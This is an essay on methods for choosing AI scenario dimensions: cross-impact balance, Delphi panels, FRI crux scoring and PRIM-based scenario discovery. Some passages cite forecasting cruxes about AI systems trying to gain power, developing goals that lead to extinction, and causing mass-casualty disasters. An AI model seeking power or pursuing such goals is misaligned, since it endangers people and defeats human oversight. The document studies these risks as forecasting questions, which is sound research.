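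If a workshop had picked growth and access as its axes, two quadrants of its matrix would be empty, because no consistent scenario combines fast growth with diffuse access or slow growth with concentrated access. The two consistent scenarios differ on all three descriptors, so a single axis would be enough to tell them apart. A workshop group might also have noticed through discussion that growth and access are not independent, but with cross-impact balance, anyone can trace the empty quadrants to particular scores and dispute those scores.

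### How much depends on a single score

Suppose one expert believes that strict regulation slows capability growth more than the panel assumed, and changes the effect of strict regulation on fast growth from −1 to −2 and on slow growth from +1 to +2. In the first surviving scenario, fast growth now scores −1 and slow growth +1, so the scenario fails. This one-point change removes the only scenario in which AI advances quickly and leaves only slow growth with diffuse access and light regulation.

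The matrix contains twelve independent scores, because each outcome's score determines its rival's. Raising or lowering one score by one point gives 24 possible changes. Sixteen leave the two surviving scenarios unchanged, four remove one of them, and four add a third scenario in one of the empty quadrants. So a third of these small changes alter the set of scenarios. An example with three descriptors exaggerates the problem, because each outcome receives only two scores and one of them can easily decide the result. With fifteen descriptors, each outcome receives fourteen scores, although close results can still occur.

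The scenario that the expert's change removes is still informative. Weimer-Jehle describes a procedure, succession, that replaces every losing outcome in a combination with its strongest rival and then repeats the test. If ties leave an outcome unchanged, succession on the revised matrix leads from fast growth under strict regulation to slow growth, which brings a loosening of the rules. Growth then picks up while access spreads, access becomes concentrated again, and strict regulation returns. After five steps the procedure is back where it started, in a loop that Weimer-Jehle calls a cyclic attractor. A policy team might find this cycle more interesting than either stable scenario, but would miss it if they used the software only to find consistent combinations. Unlike the list of consistent scenarios, the cycle also depends on the updating rule.

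Analysts can test how fragile a result is by varying the scores at random. Ross and Ross (2026) do this for Germany's energy transition in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*. Each score has a confidence level from 1 to 5, and the program draws the score from a wider range when confidence is low. It also adds random disturbances to the whole matrix. Ross and Ross define a scenario's robustness as the share of runs in which it remains consistent. In the AI example, small random changes to all the scores would leave each of the two surviving scenarios consistent in only about half of the runs, because both depend on a tie over growth. Reporting that figure, rather than only calling the scenarios "consistent", would lead readers to treat them much more cautiously.

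A simpler remedy is to tolerate small inconsistencies. Two of the combinations, fast/diffuse/light and slow/concentrated/strict, were rejected because one outcome scores two points below its rival. If the team accepts a gap of two points, it can keep both, and the growth-by-access matrix has a scenario in every quadrant. These four scenarios are the filtered set from the earlier comparison. But two points is a generous tolerance for such a small cross-impact matrix, and a team that wants four scenarios will be tempted to choose whatever tolerance produces them.

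Disagreement among experts is harder to treat as random error. Weimer-Jehle's book covers several ways of handling it, including adding up the experts' matrices, running a Delphi survey and evaluating each matrix separately. Separate evaluation shows which disagreements affect the scenarios. In the AI example, experts could differ by a point on how slow growth affects access without changing the result. But their disagreement over how strict regulation affects growth determines whether the set contains a fast-growth scenario. This disagreement is close to a crux, though the panel would have found it by calculation after scoring everything else.

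### What users of the method report

Researchers have used CIB mainly to write the social and political background for energy and climate models, and they commonly attribute seven benefits to it. They say it makes scenarios more consistent and covers the possible futures more completely. They also report that the process is more transparent and easier to reproduce, leaves less room for subjective preferences and wishful thinking, and reveals interactions between social and technical developments that their models omit. The matrix is a valuable record of what the experts believed, especially if they write down their reasons, and scoring it gives people from different disciplines a common task.

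Some of these benefits are better supported than others. Greater consistency is partly true by definition, because the algorithm selects scenarios that pass a consistency test. Coverage is complete only within the space that the team has defined. The case for transparency is stronger because it doesn't depend on the scores being correct. An official who doubts that strict regulation hinders growth can find the score, read the reason for it, change it and run the analysis again, which isn't possible with scenarios that a group agreed on informally.

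Users have also reported seven difficulties. The most common complaint is the time required. Ten descriptors with three outcomes each require 810 scores, which is often too much work for smaller projects. This leads to the second difficulty, which is that teams limit the number of descriptors to keep the matrix manageable. They then work with broad categories, leave out factors of secondary but real importance, and may argue at length about what to drop. The third is that requiring consistency excludes some futures worth discussing, such as a vision that people want to work towards even though current influences oppose it.

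The remaining subjectivity is probably the most serious difficulty, because users can overlook it. Kemp-Benedict, who otherwise recommends the method, warned that the worldviews of the people who fill in the matrix influence the results and that the formal procedure masks this. As in any workshop, a consensus score may also reflect a majority vote or the authority of a senior member. Weimer-Jehle acknowledges in the 2023 book that CIB is limited because it studies people's mental models of reality and not reality itself.

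CIB scores pairs of factors, so it also has trouble when a third factor changes the relationship between two others. For example, strict regulation might slow growth only while access is concentrated, because regulators cannot control models that people have already downloaded. A single score cannot express this. Ross and Ross handle a similar case with a special rule that makes faster permitting help the electricity grid more when public acceptance is high. Such rules work, but each one makes the matrix harder to explain. CIB cannot replace a quantitative model where one exists.

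Inexperienced teams make mistakes at every step of a CIB project, and experts who don't understand the purpose of the scoring may do it badly or resist it. In one project, one group adapted easily and the other was reluctant. CIB also covers only the middle of the scenario process, so a team needs other methods to choose the descriptors beforehand and, if many scenarios survive, to select a few afterwards.

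Most of these reports come from people who chose the method, often including its developers, and failed projects are less likely to be published. The difficulties they report are therefore more convincing than the benefits, since users had little reason to invent them. The reports also suggest that workshops are better for projects that have little time or want to express participants' visions, while CIB is better for those that must justify their scenarios to outsiders.

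### Crowds and language models as scorers

Recent work tries to make the matrix easier to fill in. For *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026) recruited experts on renewable energy through a post on X. Visitors answered questions about their experience, publications and professional roles, and those who met at least one criterion could score the influences among seven factors. Each factor could be high or low, which makes 168 scores in all. In two weeks, 31 people qualified and 14 of them finished. Thompson and colleagues think the time and mental effort required may explain why more than half gave up.

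The software took the median of the 14 answers for each score, and the analysis produced two consistent scenarios, one with all seven factors high and one with all seven low. Thompson and colleagues wanted at least three scenarios, so they allowed a gap of two points and obtained a third, in which awareness of renewable energy is high but people see little value in it and little support for it. They describe the all-high scenario as possibly unrealistic and the all-low scenario as unrealistic. They consider the mixed scenario more realistic, although it failed the strict test.

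Results of this kind are common enough that Weimer-Jehle's book has a section on "bipolar" sets and their causes. One cause follows from the algorithm. If experts believe that every favourable outcome promotes all the other favourable ones, and every unfavourable outcome all the other unfavourable ones, the best and worst cases must both be consistent, whatever the exact scores. Factors such as awareness, ease of use and social influence are likely to get such scores, because they are all defined as conditions that encourage people to adopt a technology. The calculation then adds little to what the team assumed when it chose the factors, and it produces the same best and worst cases that practitioners used to write without an algorithm.

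*A methodology for consistent scenario construction through novel crowdsourcing* (Thompson, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the same project, also applies the procedure to the adoption of AI in higher education and produces four scenarios. Perceptions of AI and support for it are strong in one, weak in another and mixed in the other two. In one of the mixed scenarios, teaching staff know a good deal about AI tools but see little value in them and feel little social pressure to use them. Thompson considers the mixed scenarios the closest to present conditions in universities. The four scenarios concern the uptake of existing tools, so they provide no direct evidence about scenarios of advanced AI, but they show that a crowdsourced matrix can produce mixed scenarios as well as the two extremes.

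Crowdsourcing makes it easier to reach experts from different countries and professions, whereas a conventional panel often consists of people the organisers already know. But it doesn't shorten the scoring, and using the median hides disagreement. If eight experts give a score of −1 and six give −2, the matrix contains −1, and readers won't learn that a score of −2 might have ruled out one of the scenarios.

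Ross and Ross go further and replace the human experts with a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which simulated five specialists, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society, and European and global affairs. The simulated panel chose 15 descriptors with three outcomes each, which allow more than 14 million combinations, and scored the influences among them, which requires 1,890 scores. Ross and Ross told the model to argue and not to agree too quickly. The transcripts, which also cover later stages of the analysis, run to more than 250,000 words. The whole process takes days instead of the months needed for a conventional one.

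This largely removes the problem of time, and anyone can inspect the reasoning behind each score. But five characters played by one model are not independent sources of knowledge, and they may share mistakes even after arguing with each other. The study is a proof of concept and does not show how closely a human panel would have agreed with the scores. Ross and Ross also caution that a consistent combination may still be hard to turn into a coherent story, because the descriptors can carry assumptions that conflict when a writer combines them. They advise users to check the storyline if the scenarios are meant for communication or decisions.

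### Who lists the descriptors

CIB tests combinations of descriptors that somebody has already listed, so it answers only part of the question of which dimensions to use. In the crowdsourcing study, most of the selection took place before the CIB analysis began. Thompson and colleagues found 36 factors in the research literature. Asking experts about every pair would have required 1,260 judgements, even before dividing the factors into high and low, so they took estimates of the factors' effects on one another from published statistical studies. They then used a separate technique to calculate direct and indirect influence, and kept the seven factors that drove the system most strongly or were the most precarious, meaning influential and highly uncertain.

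That technique depends on a large body of published measurements. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that it would be harder to apply in emerging fields, and advanced AI is one. A team writing AI scenarios would probably have to get its list of descriptors from a workshop, a survey or the literature. If that source left out conflict between states, for example, the matrix would too, because the calculation doesn't add descriptors.

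Adding a descriptor to the list can also change the results for the descriptors already on it. Suppose the AI panel adds public investment in computing, which can be large or small. Large investment gives fast growth +1 and slow growth −1, small investment does the reverse, and no other descriptor influences investment. Two of the sixteen combinations are consistent: the earlier fast-growth scenario with large investment, and the earlier slow-growth scenario with small investment. But the fast-growth scenario no longer depends on a tie, so it now survives even if the sceptical expert changes the effect of strict regulation on fast growth from −1 to −2. Whether that expert's opinion eliminates the scenario therefore depends on a factor that the original panel had not thought to include.

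Once a list of descriptors exists, CIB can help narrow it down. A descriptor with the same outcome in every consistent scenario cannot distinguish between them, so it belongs in the background. Descriptors that always change together can share an axis, as all three do in the AI example. The matrix also indicates which descriptors most influence the rest. If we ignore signs and count only the first-named outcomes, the scores for growth's influence on the other two descriptors add up to 6, while those for access and regulation add up to 4 each.

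A factor with little influence in the matrix can still be important to the user. The official deciding on a licensing law needs scenarios in which regulation varies while growth stays the same, even though regulation has less influence than growth. The two consistent scenarios don't allow this comparison, because strict regulation appears only with fast growth and light regulation only with slow growth. If the scores are right, regulation and growth are hard to separate in the long run. But for the decision on the law, the inconsistent combination of fast growth, concentrated access and light regulation may be the most relevant of the eight.

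## The case for asking expert panels: Delphi surveys and cruxes

A team that uses cross-impact balance still needs a source for its descriptors, and on technical subjects it will usually ask experts. A Delphi survey lets experts exchange views without the deference to senior colleagues that can distort a workshop. They answer the same questions in several rounds without knowing who gave which answer, and between rounds the organisers show them how the group answered and why. The RAND Corporation developed the technique in the 1950s, and researchers now often use it to build scenarios.

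### From projections to scenarios

*Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study* (Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck, 2021) describes each step of a study on how air passengers might travel from door to door in 2035. The researchers used a literature review and 18 interviews to draft 51 projections, which are short statements about the future that panellists can judge. They then discussed the list with other mobility researchers and cut it to 17, because long questionnaires make panellists drop out.

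They then invited 113 people from airlines, airports, ground transport and the wider mobility industry, and 43 took part. Each panellist rated every projection for probability, impact and desirability, each on a seven-point scale, and could add comments. For the second round, the researchers sent each panellist their own ratings, the spread of the group's ratings and a summary of the panel's reasons. Thirty-eight then rated the projections again.

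Schmalz and colleagues measured the panel's agreement by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the ratings. Seven of the 17 projections had an interquartile range of one point or less. A cluster analysis grouped these seven by their average probability, impact and desirability, and each group became a scenario. Four projections formed "personalised travel", two formed "integrated travel", and the last was the only one in "game changer".

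The procedure is easy to trace and requires little work from each expert. A panellist gave 51 ratings per round, far fewer than the hundreds of scores that a cross-impact matrix can need. But the resulting scenarios have no dimension in common. The cluster analysis would put two projections in the same scenario if they were equally likely, important and desirable, even if they were otherwise unrelated. Schmalz and colleagues also point out that passengers in 2035 could experience the first two scenarios together. An airport can't use the set to learn how an investment would fare under each outcome of a single uncertainty.

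The ten projections without consensus are probably a better source of dimensions. Schmalz and colleagues interpreted the disagreement as uncertainty and discussed these projections separately from the scenarios. A team looking for dimensions could instead make axes from the disputed projections and put the likely, agreed ones into the background of every story. TU Graz, an Austrian university of technology, describes another possibility. After two to five rounds, the estimates either lie close together or form clusters, and each cluster can represent an alternative future. If half of an AI panel expects fast growth with concentrated access and the other half expects slow growth with diffuse access, the panel has produced two scenarios that differ in growth and access.

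Agreement among experts doesn't mean they are certain, however. If every panellist rates a projection's probability at 4 on a seven-point scale, the interquartile range is zero and the projection counts as a consensus, although the whole panel is unsure whether it will happen. The "game changer" comes close to this, with an average probability of 4.5. A team that looks only for dissent would miss such uncertainties, so it should also consider projections whose average probability is near the middle of the scale.

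### What feedback does to dissent

Nowack, Endrikat and Guenther's *Review of Delphi-based scenario studies* (2011) is a systematic review of how researchers had combined Delphi surveys with scenarios. They note that Herman Kahn could rely on his own genius and RAND's resources, and ask how people without these advantages can produce scenarios that are creative, credible and objective at once. They think Delphi is a promising answer. To ensure quality, they mainly advise using Delphi in only one phase of the scenario process, so that the team can fit its design to the task.

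This advice makes sense because collecting ideas requires open questions and a panel that includes people with unusual views, while judging ideas requires fixed wording so that the ratings are comparable. The air travel study mostly follows the advice, since it collected ideas through interviews and used the Delphi rounds to judge them. Still, the advice comes from a review of study designs, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the design.

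A common worry about Delphi is that feedback produces conformity. Anonymity protects panellists from pressure by a powerful individual, but not from pressure by a majority. Someone who rated a projection 2 and then learns that most people rated it 5 may change their rating because the others' reasons are good, or to avoid being the odd one out. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), one participant doubled a forecast because most of the others were higher, and gave "Wisdom of the crowds" as the reason. This can be sensible, since other people's opinions are evidence, but if everyone does it, the answers converge without anyone having learned more about the subject.

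The usual statistics cannot distinguish learning from conformity, because the spread of answers falls in both cases. The spread can also fall without anyone changing their mind, if the panellists who leave tend to hold minority views. Five of the 43 panellists in the air travel study left after the first round.

Conformity does more harm in choosing dimensions than in forecasting, because the team is looking for dissent. One remedy is to pick candidate dimensions from the first round, before any feedback, and use the later rounds to find out why people differ. Some first-round dissent will only reflect different readings of an unclear question. Dissent that survives feedback is more likely to reflect real disagreement, but by then some real disagreements may have disappeared. The team will have ratings from before and after feedback anyway, so it can compare them with almost no extra work.

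Even lasting dissent may not matter, since AI experts could disagree for years about which country will make the most chips in 2035 without this affecting their other expectations. Impact ratings help a little, but a panellist who rates a projection's impact at 6 out of 7 hasn't said what it would affect.

### How to find a crux

A search for cruxes starts by settling this point. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make and use forecasts, has developed a procedure for such searches and tried it in two studies of AI risk. Participants first consider a larger question, which FRI calls the ultimate question, and then look for smaller questions whose answers would change their view of it.

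The ultimate question in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, for about an hour each. The interviewer asked for the probability of extinction, and then for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by a certain year and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best candidate, made it more specific and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. Most interviews then repeated this for two later years, so the events formed a path of increasingly strong warning signs.

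Experts' ideas are often too vague to forecast. For example, "major progress in interpretability" could mean many things. A team of question writers therefore turned the ideas into 75 questions with explicit criteria for a yes. They tried to keep each expert's meaning while making sure people could later agree on the answer. They also adjusted thresholds when a yes or no seemed almost certain, because people learn little from such questions.

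Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick forecasts to help choose 13 questions for a longer survey, including two popular ones from a forecasting website. They excluded questions that closely resembled a higher-ranked one. To represent the concerned experts at this stage, they used five colleagues who knew the experts' views well, but the colleagues' choices were a poor guide to what the experts later found informative. This suggests that a scenario team may go wrong if it guesses what an absent camp would say.

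In the longer survey, the forecasters gave the probability that the answer to each crux would be yes, and the probability of extinction if it was. These two numbers and the original forecast determine the probability of extinction if the answer is no. The original forecast also limits how likely a large increase can be. To be consistent, someone who puts extinction at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that forecast to 1%.

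Rosenberg and colleagues took their cruxes from debates instead of interviews. For eight weeks, 11 people who were very concerned about an AI catastrophe debated 11 sceptics on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, in which both summarised the other's view before proposing cruxes. The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts that took ten minutes, then chose four for forecasts that took about an hour.

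Unlike a Delphi survey that aims at consensus, this procedure can succeed even if nobody changes their mind, which is an advantage because opponents seldom win each other over. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done research jointly with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. Some of the last group said they now better understood the conditions under which each side was right, which is the kind of knowledge a scenario team needs.

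### How FRI scores a crux

FRI's two scores use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a forecast that moves from q to p, it is

**K(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))**

and it is zero if the forecast stays the same. Let U stand for a yes to the ultimate question and C for a yes to the crux. The *value of information* (VOI) is the movement a forecaster expects on average, weighting each answer by its probability:

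**VOI = P(C) · K(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) · K(P(U|not C), P(U))**

Forecasters who are almost certain about U have little left to learn, so their scores are always low. To compare people fairly, FRI divides the VOI by its maximum, which is the value of learning the answer to U itself:

**Maximum VOI = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))**

The resulting percentage is the share of a person's uncertainty about U that the crux would remove on average.

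The other score, the *value of discrimination* (VOD), is about two people, or two camps. If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a). The VOD is their disagreement today minus the disagreement to expect once they know the answer to the crux:

**VOD = D(a, b) − [w · D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) · D(a₀, b₀)]**

Here a₁ and b₁ are the forecasts after a yes, a₀ and b₀ are those after a no, and w is a compromise between the two camps' probabilities for the crux (the geometric mean of their odds, converted back into a probability). FRI calls a crux convergent if the VOD is positive and divergent if it is negative.

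### A crux that can widen a disagreement

Suppose a concerned camp puts the probability of some harm from AI at 20%, and would move to 30% if the answer to a crux is yes and to 10% if it is no. A sceptical camp puts it at 2%, and would move to 6% if the answer is yes and to 1% if it is no. The scores in the table use base-10 logarithms.

| | Now | If yes | If no | Probability of a yes | VOI | Share of uncertainty removed |
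|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concerned camp** | 20% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 0.0141 | 6.5% |
| **Sceptical camp** | 2% | 6% | 1% | 20% | 0.0034 | 8.0% |
| **Gap in points** | 18 | 24 | 9 | – | – | – |

The forecasts imply the probability of a yes, because today's forecast must be the weighted average of the forecasts after a yes and after a no. For the concerned camp, 20% is halfway between 10% and 30%, so the probability of a yes is 50%. For the sceptics, 2% is a fifth of the way from 1% to 6%, so the probability is 20%. The crux has a much higher VOI for the concerned camp, but it would remove a slightly larger share of the uncertainty of the sceptics, who have less to begin with.

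A no would halve the gap between the camps, from 18 points to 9, while a yes would widen it to 24. Both camps would become more worried after a yes, but the concerned camp would move by 10 points and the sceptics by only 4. So a question can be very informative for both camps even if one of its answers would widen their disagreement. A scenario team can still use such a question, because both camps agree that the two futures differ in an important way.

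The VOD of this crux is still positive. The camps' odds for a yes are 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the compromise is 1 to 2, or a probability of one third. On FRI's measure, the disagreement is 0.196 today, 0.198 after a yes and 0.094 after a no. The expected disagreement once the answer is known is 0.129, so the VOD is 0.067, about a third of the present disagreement. A yes adds six points to the gap but barely changes FRI's measure, because the sceptics' forecast would rise from a tenth of the concerned camp's to a fifth. So whether a disagreement widens depends partly on whether one compares forecasts by subtraction or by ratio.

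The gap is expected to narrow only because the camps disagree about how likely a yes is. Suppose the sceptics also gave it 50%, and would move from 2% to 3% or 1%. The gap would then become 27 points or 9, which average to the current 18. The same holds for any crux to which both camps give the same probability. Weighted by that probability, each camp's two possible forecasts average to its present one, so the average gap cannot shrink. On FRI's logarithmic measure, the VOD of such a crux is never positive.

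A team that used VOD to choose dimensions would rank a question near the bottom when the camps gave the same odds on it, even if both camps thought a great deal depended on the answer. VOI is therefore the better guide for scenarios, though VOD is more useful for deciding which research might settle a dispute.

VOI also has the drawback of giving little weight to very unlikely events. A one-in-a-thousand event that would raise the sceptics' forecast from 2% to 50% has only about a sixth of the VOI of the crux in the example. Rosenberg and colleagues separately consider "red flags", their term for events that would cause large updates, however improbable. A team that wants to prepare its users for shocks should do the same.

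### From a list of cruxes to dimensions

Experts who work separately propose many similar cruxes, which the team then has to consolidate. When two questions were similar, FRI kept the higher-ranked one, which is reasonable for a survey. For scenarios, it is usually better to combine them, since several narrow questions may concern one broad uncertainty. For example, the questions in *Roots of Disagreement* include whether AI will cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, whether a larger disaster will follow, and whether developers will have to shut down a system that has tried to gain power. All three concern how clearly the dangers of AI will show before they become overwhelming, which could be a scenario dimension.

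Some cruxes should not become dimensions. For example, both camps in the study would learn a lot from hearing that their peers had changed their minds. But a scenario in which experts are more worried must explain what event worried them, and that event is the better candidate for a dimension.

The team must next define the poles of each dimension. A yes to a crux is specific, while a no covers every other outcome. One of the highest-scoring questions in *Conditional Trees* combined large-scale deaths caused by AI with an ineffectual response. A no could mean that there was no disaster, or that there was one and governments dealt with it well. Because these stories are so different, a team would do better to split the question into two dimensions, the scale of the harm and the quality of the response. This problem is common among the 25 questions about alignment (making AI systems do what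 people intend). Ten of them combined several themes, mostly with an "and", in a way that the popular questions on forecasting websites did not.

Thresholds cause a similar problem. One crux in *Roots of Disagreement* is whether the US government will adopt at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by the end of 2030. This is a good forecasting question, but a world with four of the policies is nearly the same as a world with five. A scenario team needs poles that are further apart, such as one policy and ten. But if the team changes the poles, the old scores no longer apply, and it has to ask the experts for new forecasts.

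The team also needs to know how the experts interpreted "if". Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated a yes as evidence about what the world would be like, and not just as a cause. For example, the government might pass strict rules because AI has done something alarming. An expert could therefore be more worried after a yes while thinking that the rules themselves reduce the risk. A writer who overlooks this might produce a story in which regulation causes the catastrophe.

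Finally, the team should check that the dimensions are independent. Suppose the panel gives one crux a probability of 50% and another 40%. If the two are independent, the probability that both happen is 20%. If the panel puts it at 35% instead, the probability that the second happens without the first is only 5%, so one cell of the matrix describes an unlikely scenario. The team can then merge the two cruxes or replace one, as in a workshop, but it can also use the panel's numbers to estimate how strongly they are connected.

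McCaslin and colleagues did this for four cruxes. They asked superforecasters for the probability of each of the 16 combinations of answers, and for the probability of extinction given each combination. Researchers can also use such answers to calculate the VOI of a pair of cruxes, by averaging over the pair's four combinations of answers instead of a single crux's two answers. The two highest-scoring cruxes don't always make the best pair, because they may provide much the same information. But the number of combinations to assess doubles with each added crux, so cross-impact balance would be more practical for a long list.

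A dimension that seems natural to one camp can still seem odd to the other. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using another person's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. Each camp could do this with the finished matrix before anyone writes the stories. If the sceptics give all four cells the same probability of harm, the axes probably reflect only the concerned camp's view of the problem.

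### Why cruxes might suit AI scenarios

Experts on AI risk disagree widely. In *Roots of Disagreement*, the median concerned participant began with a 25% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic with 0.1%. Any workshop group is likely to lean towards one side and treat some of that side's assumptions as settled, like the team that took fast capability growth for granted. A team that has to find out what would change minds in both camps is less likely to make this mistake.

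The procedure also gives a precise meaning to the workshop ranking by impact and uncertainty. A crux has a high VOI only if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast substantially. Everyone using the procedure judges impact on the same outcome, whereas when twenty workshop participants vote on impact, one may be thinking of jobs, another of the company's share price and a third of human survival.

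Experts can also inspect and dispute the results. If a ministry asks why a scenario set includes a dimension on how well society responds to AI dangers, the team can show how much each camp's forecast depends on it. Because the original cruxes have dates and criteria, users can later check how each one resolved, and a ministry that had planned for several scenarios would know what to watch for by 2030.

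Cruxes about the longer term may be even more suitable as dimensions. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the camps differ on when AI will far exceed human abilities in all relevant fields, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. Each of these could become a descriptor with little rewording. A typical workshop of managers might come up with the first and the last, but would be less likely to think of the other two, which come from a technical debate that few managers follow.

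The main practical obstacle is the amount of work. McCaslin and colleagues consider their full procedure appropriate only for especially important topics with large research budgets. They recommend that others develop just one or two questions per interview and suggest that language models might help write and filter questions. A scenario team needs only a few dimensions, so a shorter version may well be enough.

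### Shared blind spots

Experts can propose only the cruxes they think of, and a debate between two camps directs their attention to what divides them. Both camps in *Roots of Disagreement* put the probability of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, so this question explains hardly any of their disagreement. It could still matter a great deal. For someone whose forecast is 20% but would drop to zero if powerful AI never arrived, the answer would remove almost 5% of their uncertainty, not much less than in the worked example. Calculating the question's VOI would show that it is important, but someone has to propose the question first.

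The whole range of expert disagreement may also be wrong. In the forecasting tournament that preceded the two studies, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. A scenario set with the two predicted dates as its poles would have left out the actual date. The entry *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* in You On AI Field Guide, a secondary source, reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress more generally.

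Workshops also have blind spots, probably larger ones if everyone comes from the same organisation. But a team that has consulted two opposing camps may feel that it has covered everything, which makes the remaining blind spots more dangerous. The team could reduce this risk by setting at least one pole outside the range of both camps' views, or by asking people who belong to neither camp what the two have in common.

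### Scores built on rough guesses

All of these calculations require people to state probabilities for unprecedented events. One interviewee for *Conditional Trees* would only say that the risk of extinction was between 0.1% and 50%, and nobody can calculate a single VOI from that answer. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, so probabilities are not always the best tool. Its example is a die with a star on one side that you have seen and possibly on three others that you haven't, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere from 1/6 to 4/6. A forecaster who has to give one number can't show how wide this range is.

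A scenario team can tolerate some imprecision, because it only needs to know which few cruxes matter most. But small panels can produce an unreliable order. When Rosenberg and colleagues drew repeated random samples from their 11 sceptics, they found that much of the ranking was noise. It would be safer to use the scores to eliminate cruxes that hardly anyone finds informative, and to choose among the rest on other grounds.

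### Whether the crux matters to the user

The most important of these grounds is the decision the scenarios are supposed to inform. Suppose officials will support a licensing law only if they put the probability of harm above 5%. An official who shares the concerned camp's view will support the law whatever the answer to the crux, because both 30% and 10% are above the threshold. A sceptical official will support it if the answer is yes, which puts the probability at 6%, and oppose it if the answer is no, which puts it at 1%. The crux therefore affects only the sceptical official's decision, even though its VOI is four times higher for the concerned camp. If the threshold were 0.5%, both officials would support the law whatever the answer.

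This problem also came up in *Roots of Disagreement*. One participant thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. If a government shares this view, scenarios based on what divides the two camps would be interesting background but wouldn't help it choose a policy. Dimensions that affect which policies work, such as whether other countries cooperate, would be more useful, even if all the experts agreed about them.

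The choice of the ultimate question can create the same difficulty. A company deciding whether to publish its model may care mostly about misuse, liability and what its competitors will do, and it would learn little about these from cruxes about extinction by 2100. But the procedure also works with other ultimate questions. The company could ask experts whether, within five years, it would regret publishing the model, and look for the events that would change their answers. It would probably need to interview different experts, and its managers would have to define what they would regret.

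## The case for letting a model find the dimensions that matter

Scenario discovery begins with the user's decision. An analyst runs a computer model of a proposed policy's effects under thousands of assumptions and looks for the conditions under which the policy fails. The uncertainties that define those conditions become the scenario dimensions. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the early 2000s, and *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied it to water management in California.

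### From model runs to dimensions

The procedure has three main steps:

1. The analyst gives every uncertain input a range and draws many combinations of values. The usual technique, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each range into as many intervals as there are runs and uses each interval once.
2. The model calculates the outcome of each combination, and the analyst marks the runs that count as failures, such as those in which costs exceed a limit.
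3. An algorithm searches for a region of the inputs in which failures are concentrated. This region is usually a "box", meaning a set of limits on a few inputs.

Most analysts use an algorithm called PRIM (the patient rule induction method). It starts with a box that contains all the runs and tries removing a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the runs, from either end of each input's range. In the simplest version, it cuts the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. It repeats this many times. The inputs whose ranges PRIM has cut are the candidate dimensions, and the other inputs play no part in the scenario.

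Analysts judge a box by three criteria. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that the box contains, and *density* is the share of runs in the box that are failures:

**Coverage = failures in the box / all failures**

**Density = failures in the box / all runs in the box**

*Interpretability* is how easily users can understand the box. Analysts usually approximate it by counting the restricted inputs, with fewer being better.

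Suppose an analyst runs a model of the AI licensing law 1,000 times and the law fails in 200 runs. PRIM finds a box of 150 runs, of which 120 are failures. Its coverage is 120/200, or 60%, and its density is 120/150, or 80%. The law therefore fails four times as often inside the box as in the whole sample. A larger box might contain 300 runs and 170 failures, which would raise coverage to 85% but lower density to 57%. PRIM produces a series of boxes, and the analyst has to choose one.

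If the chosen box restricts only capability growth and access, these two become the axes, and the limits of the box show where to divide them. A workshop would have to guess where "fast" growth begins. The box is one quadrant of the 2×2 matrix, and the law mostly works in the other three. But those three contain the other 80 failures, so the analyst should remove the runs in the first box and search the rest for a second box.

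### Why start from failure

Experts can disagree about a crux that doesn't affect what an official should do, and workshop participants can vote for an uncertainty that makes no difference to the options. Scenario discovery is designed to avoid both problems by including an input in the box only if it helps separate success from failure.

Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, argue for exploring all the factors before reducing them to a few, as scenario discovery does. Many scenario methods first reduce a long list of factors to a few drivers and then explore how those combine, so they can lose interesting combinations before anyone has examined them. The order matters most when effects depend on delays and feedbacks, which people find hard to work out in their heads.

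*Seeing the forest for the scenarios* (Baader, Moret and colleagues, 2026) grouped 1,000 model runs of the global energy transition into three storylines. Two of the 18 uncertain inputs were enough to explain which storyline a run belonged to. One was climate sensitivity, which is how strongly the climate reacts to greenhouse gases, and the other was demand elasticity, which is how strongly energy demand grows with factors such as income and population. The storyline with the most fossil fuel met the 2°C target only if both were low. A workshop might well have chosen climate sensitivity, but demand elasticity would be a less obvious choice.

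People who disagree about probabilities can also use the same box. A sceptic and a concerned expert may both accept that the licensing law fails under fast growth and diffuse access, even if the sceptic thinks this combination is very unlikely and the expert expects it. They only have to agree on the model and on what counts as failure, though even that agreement is hard to reach about AI.

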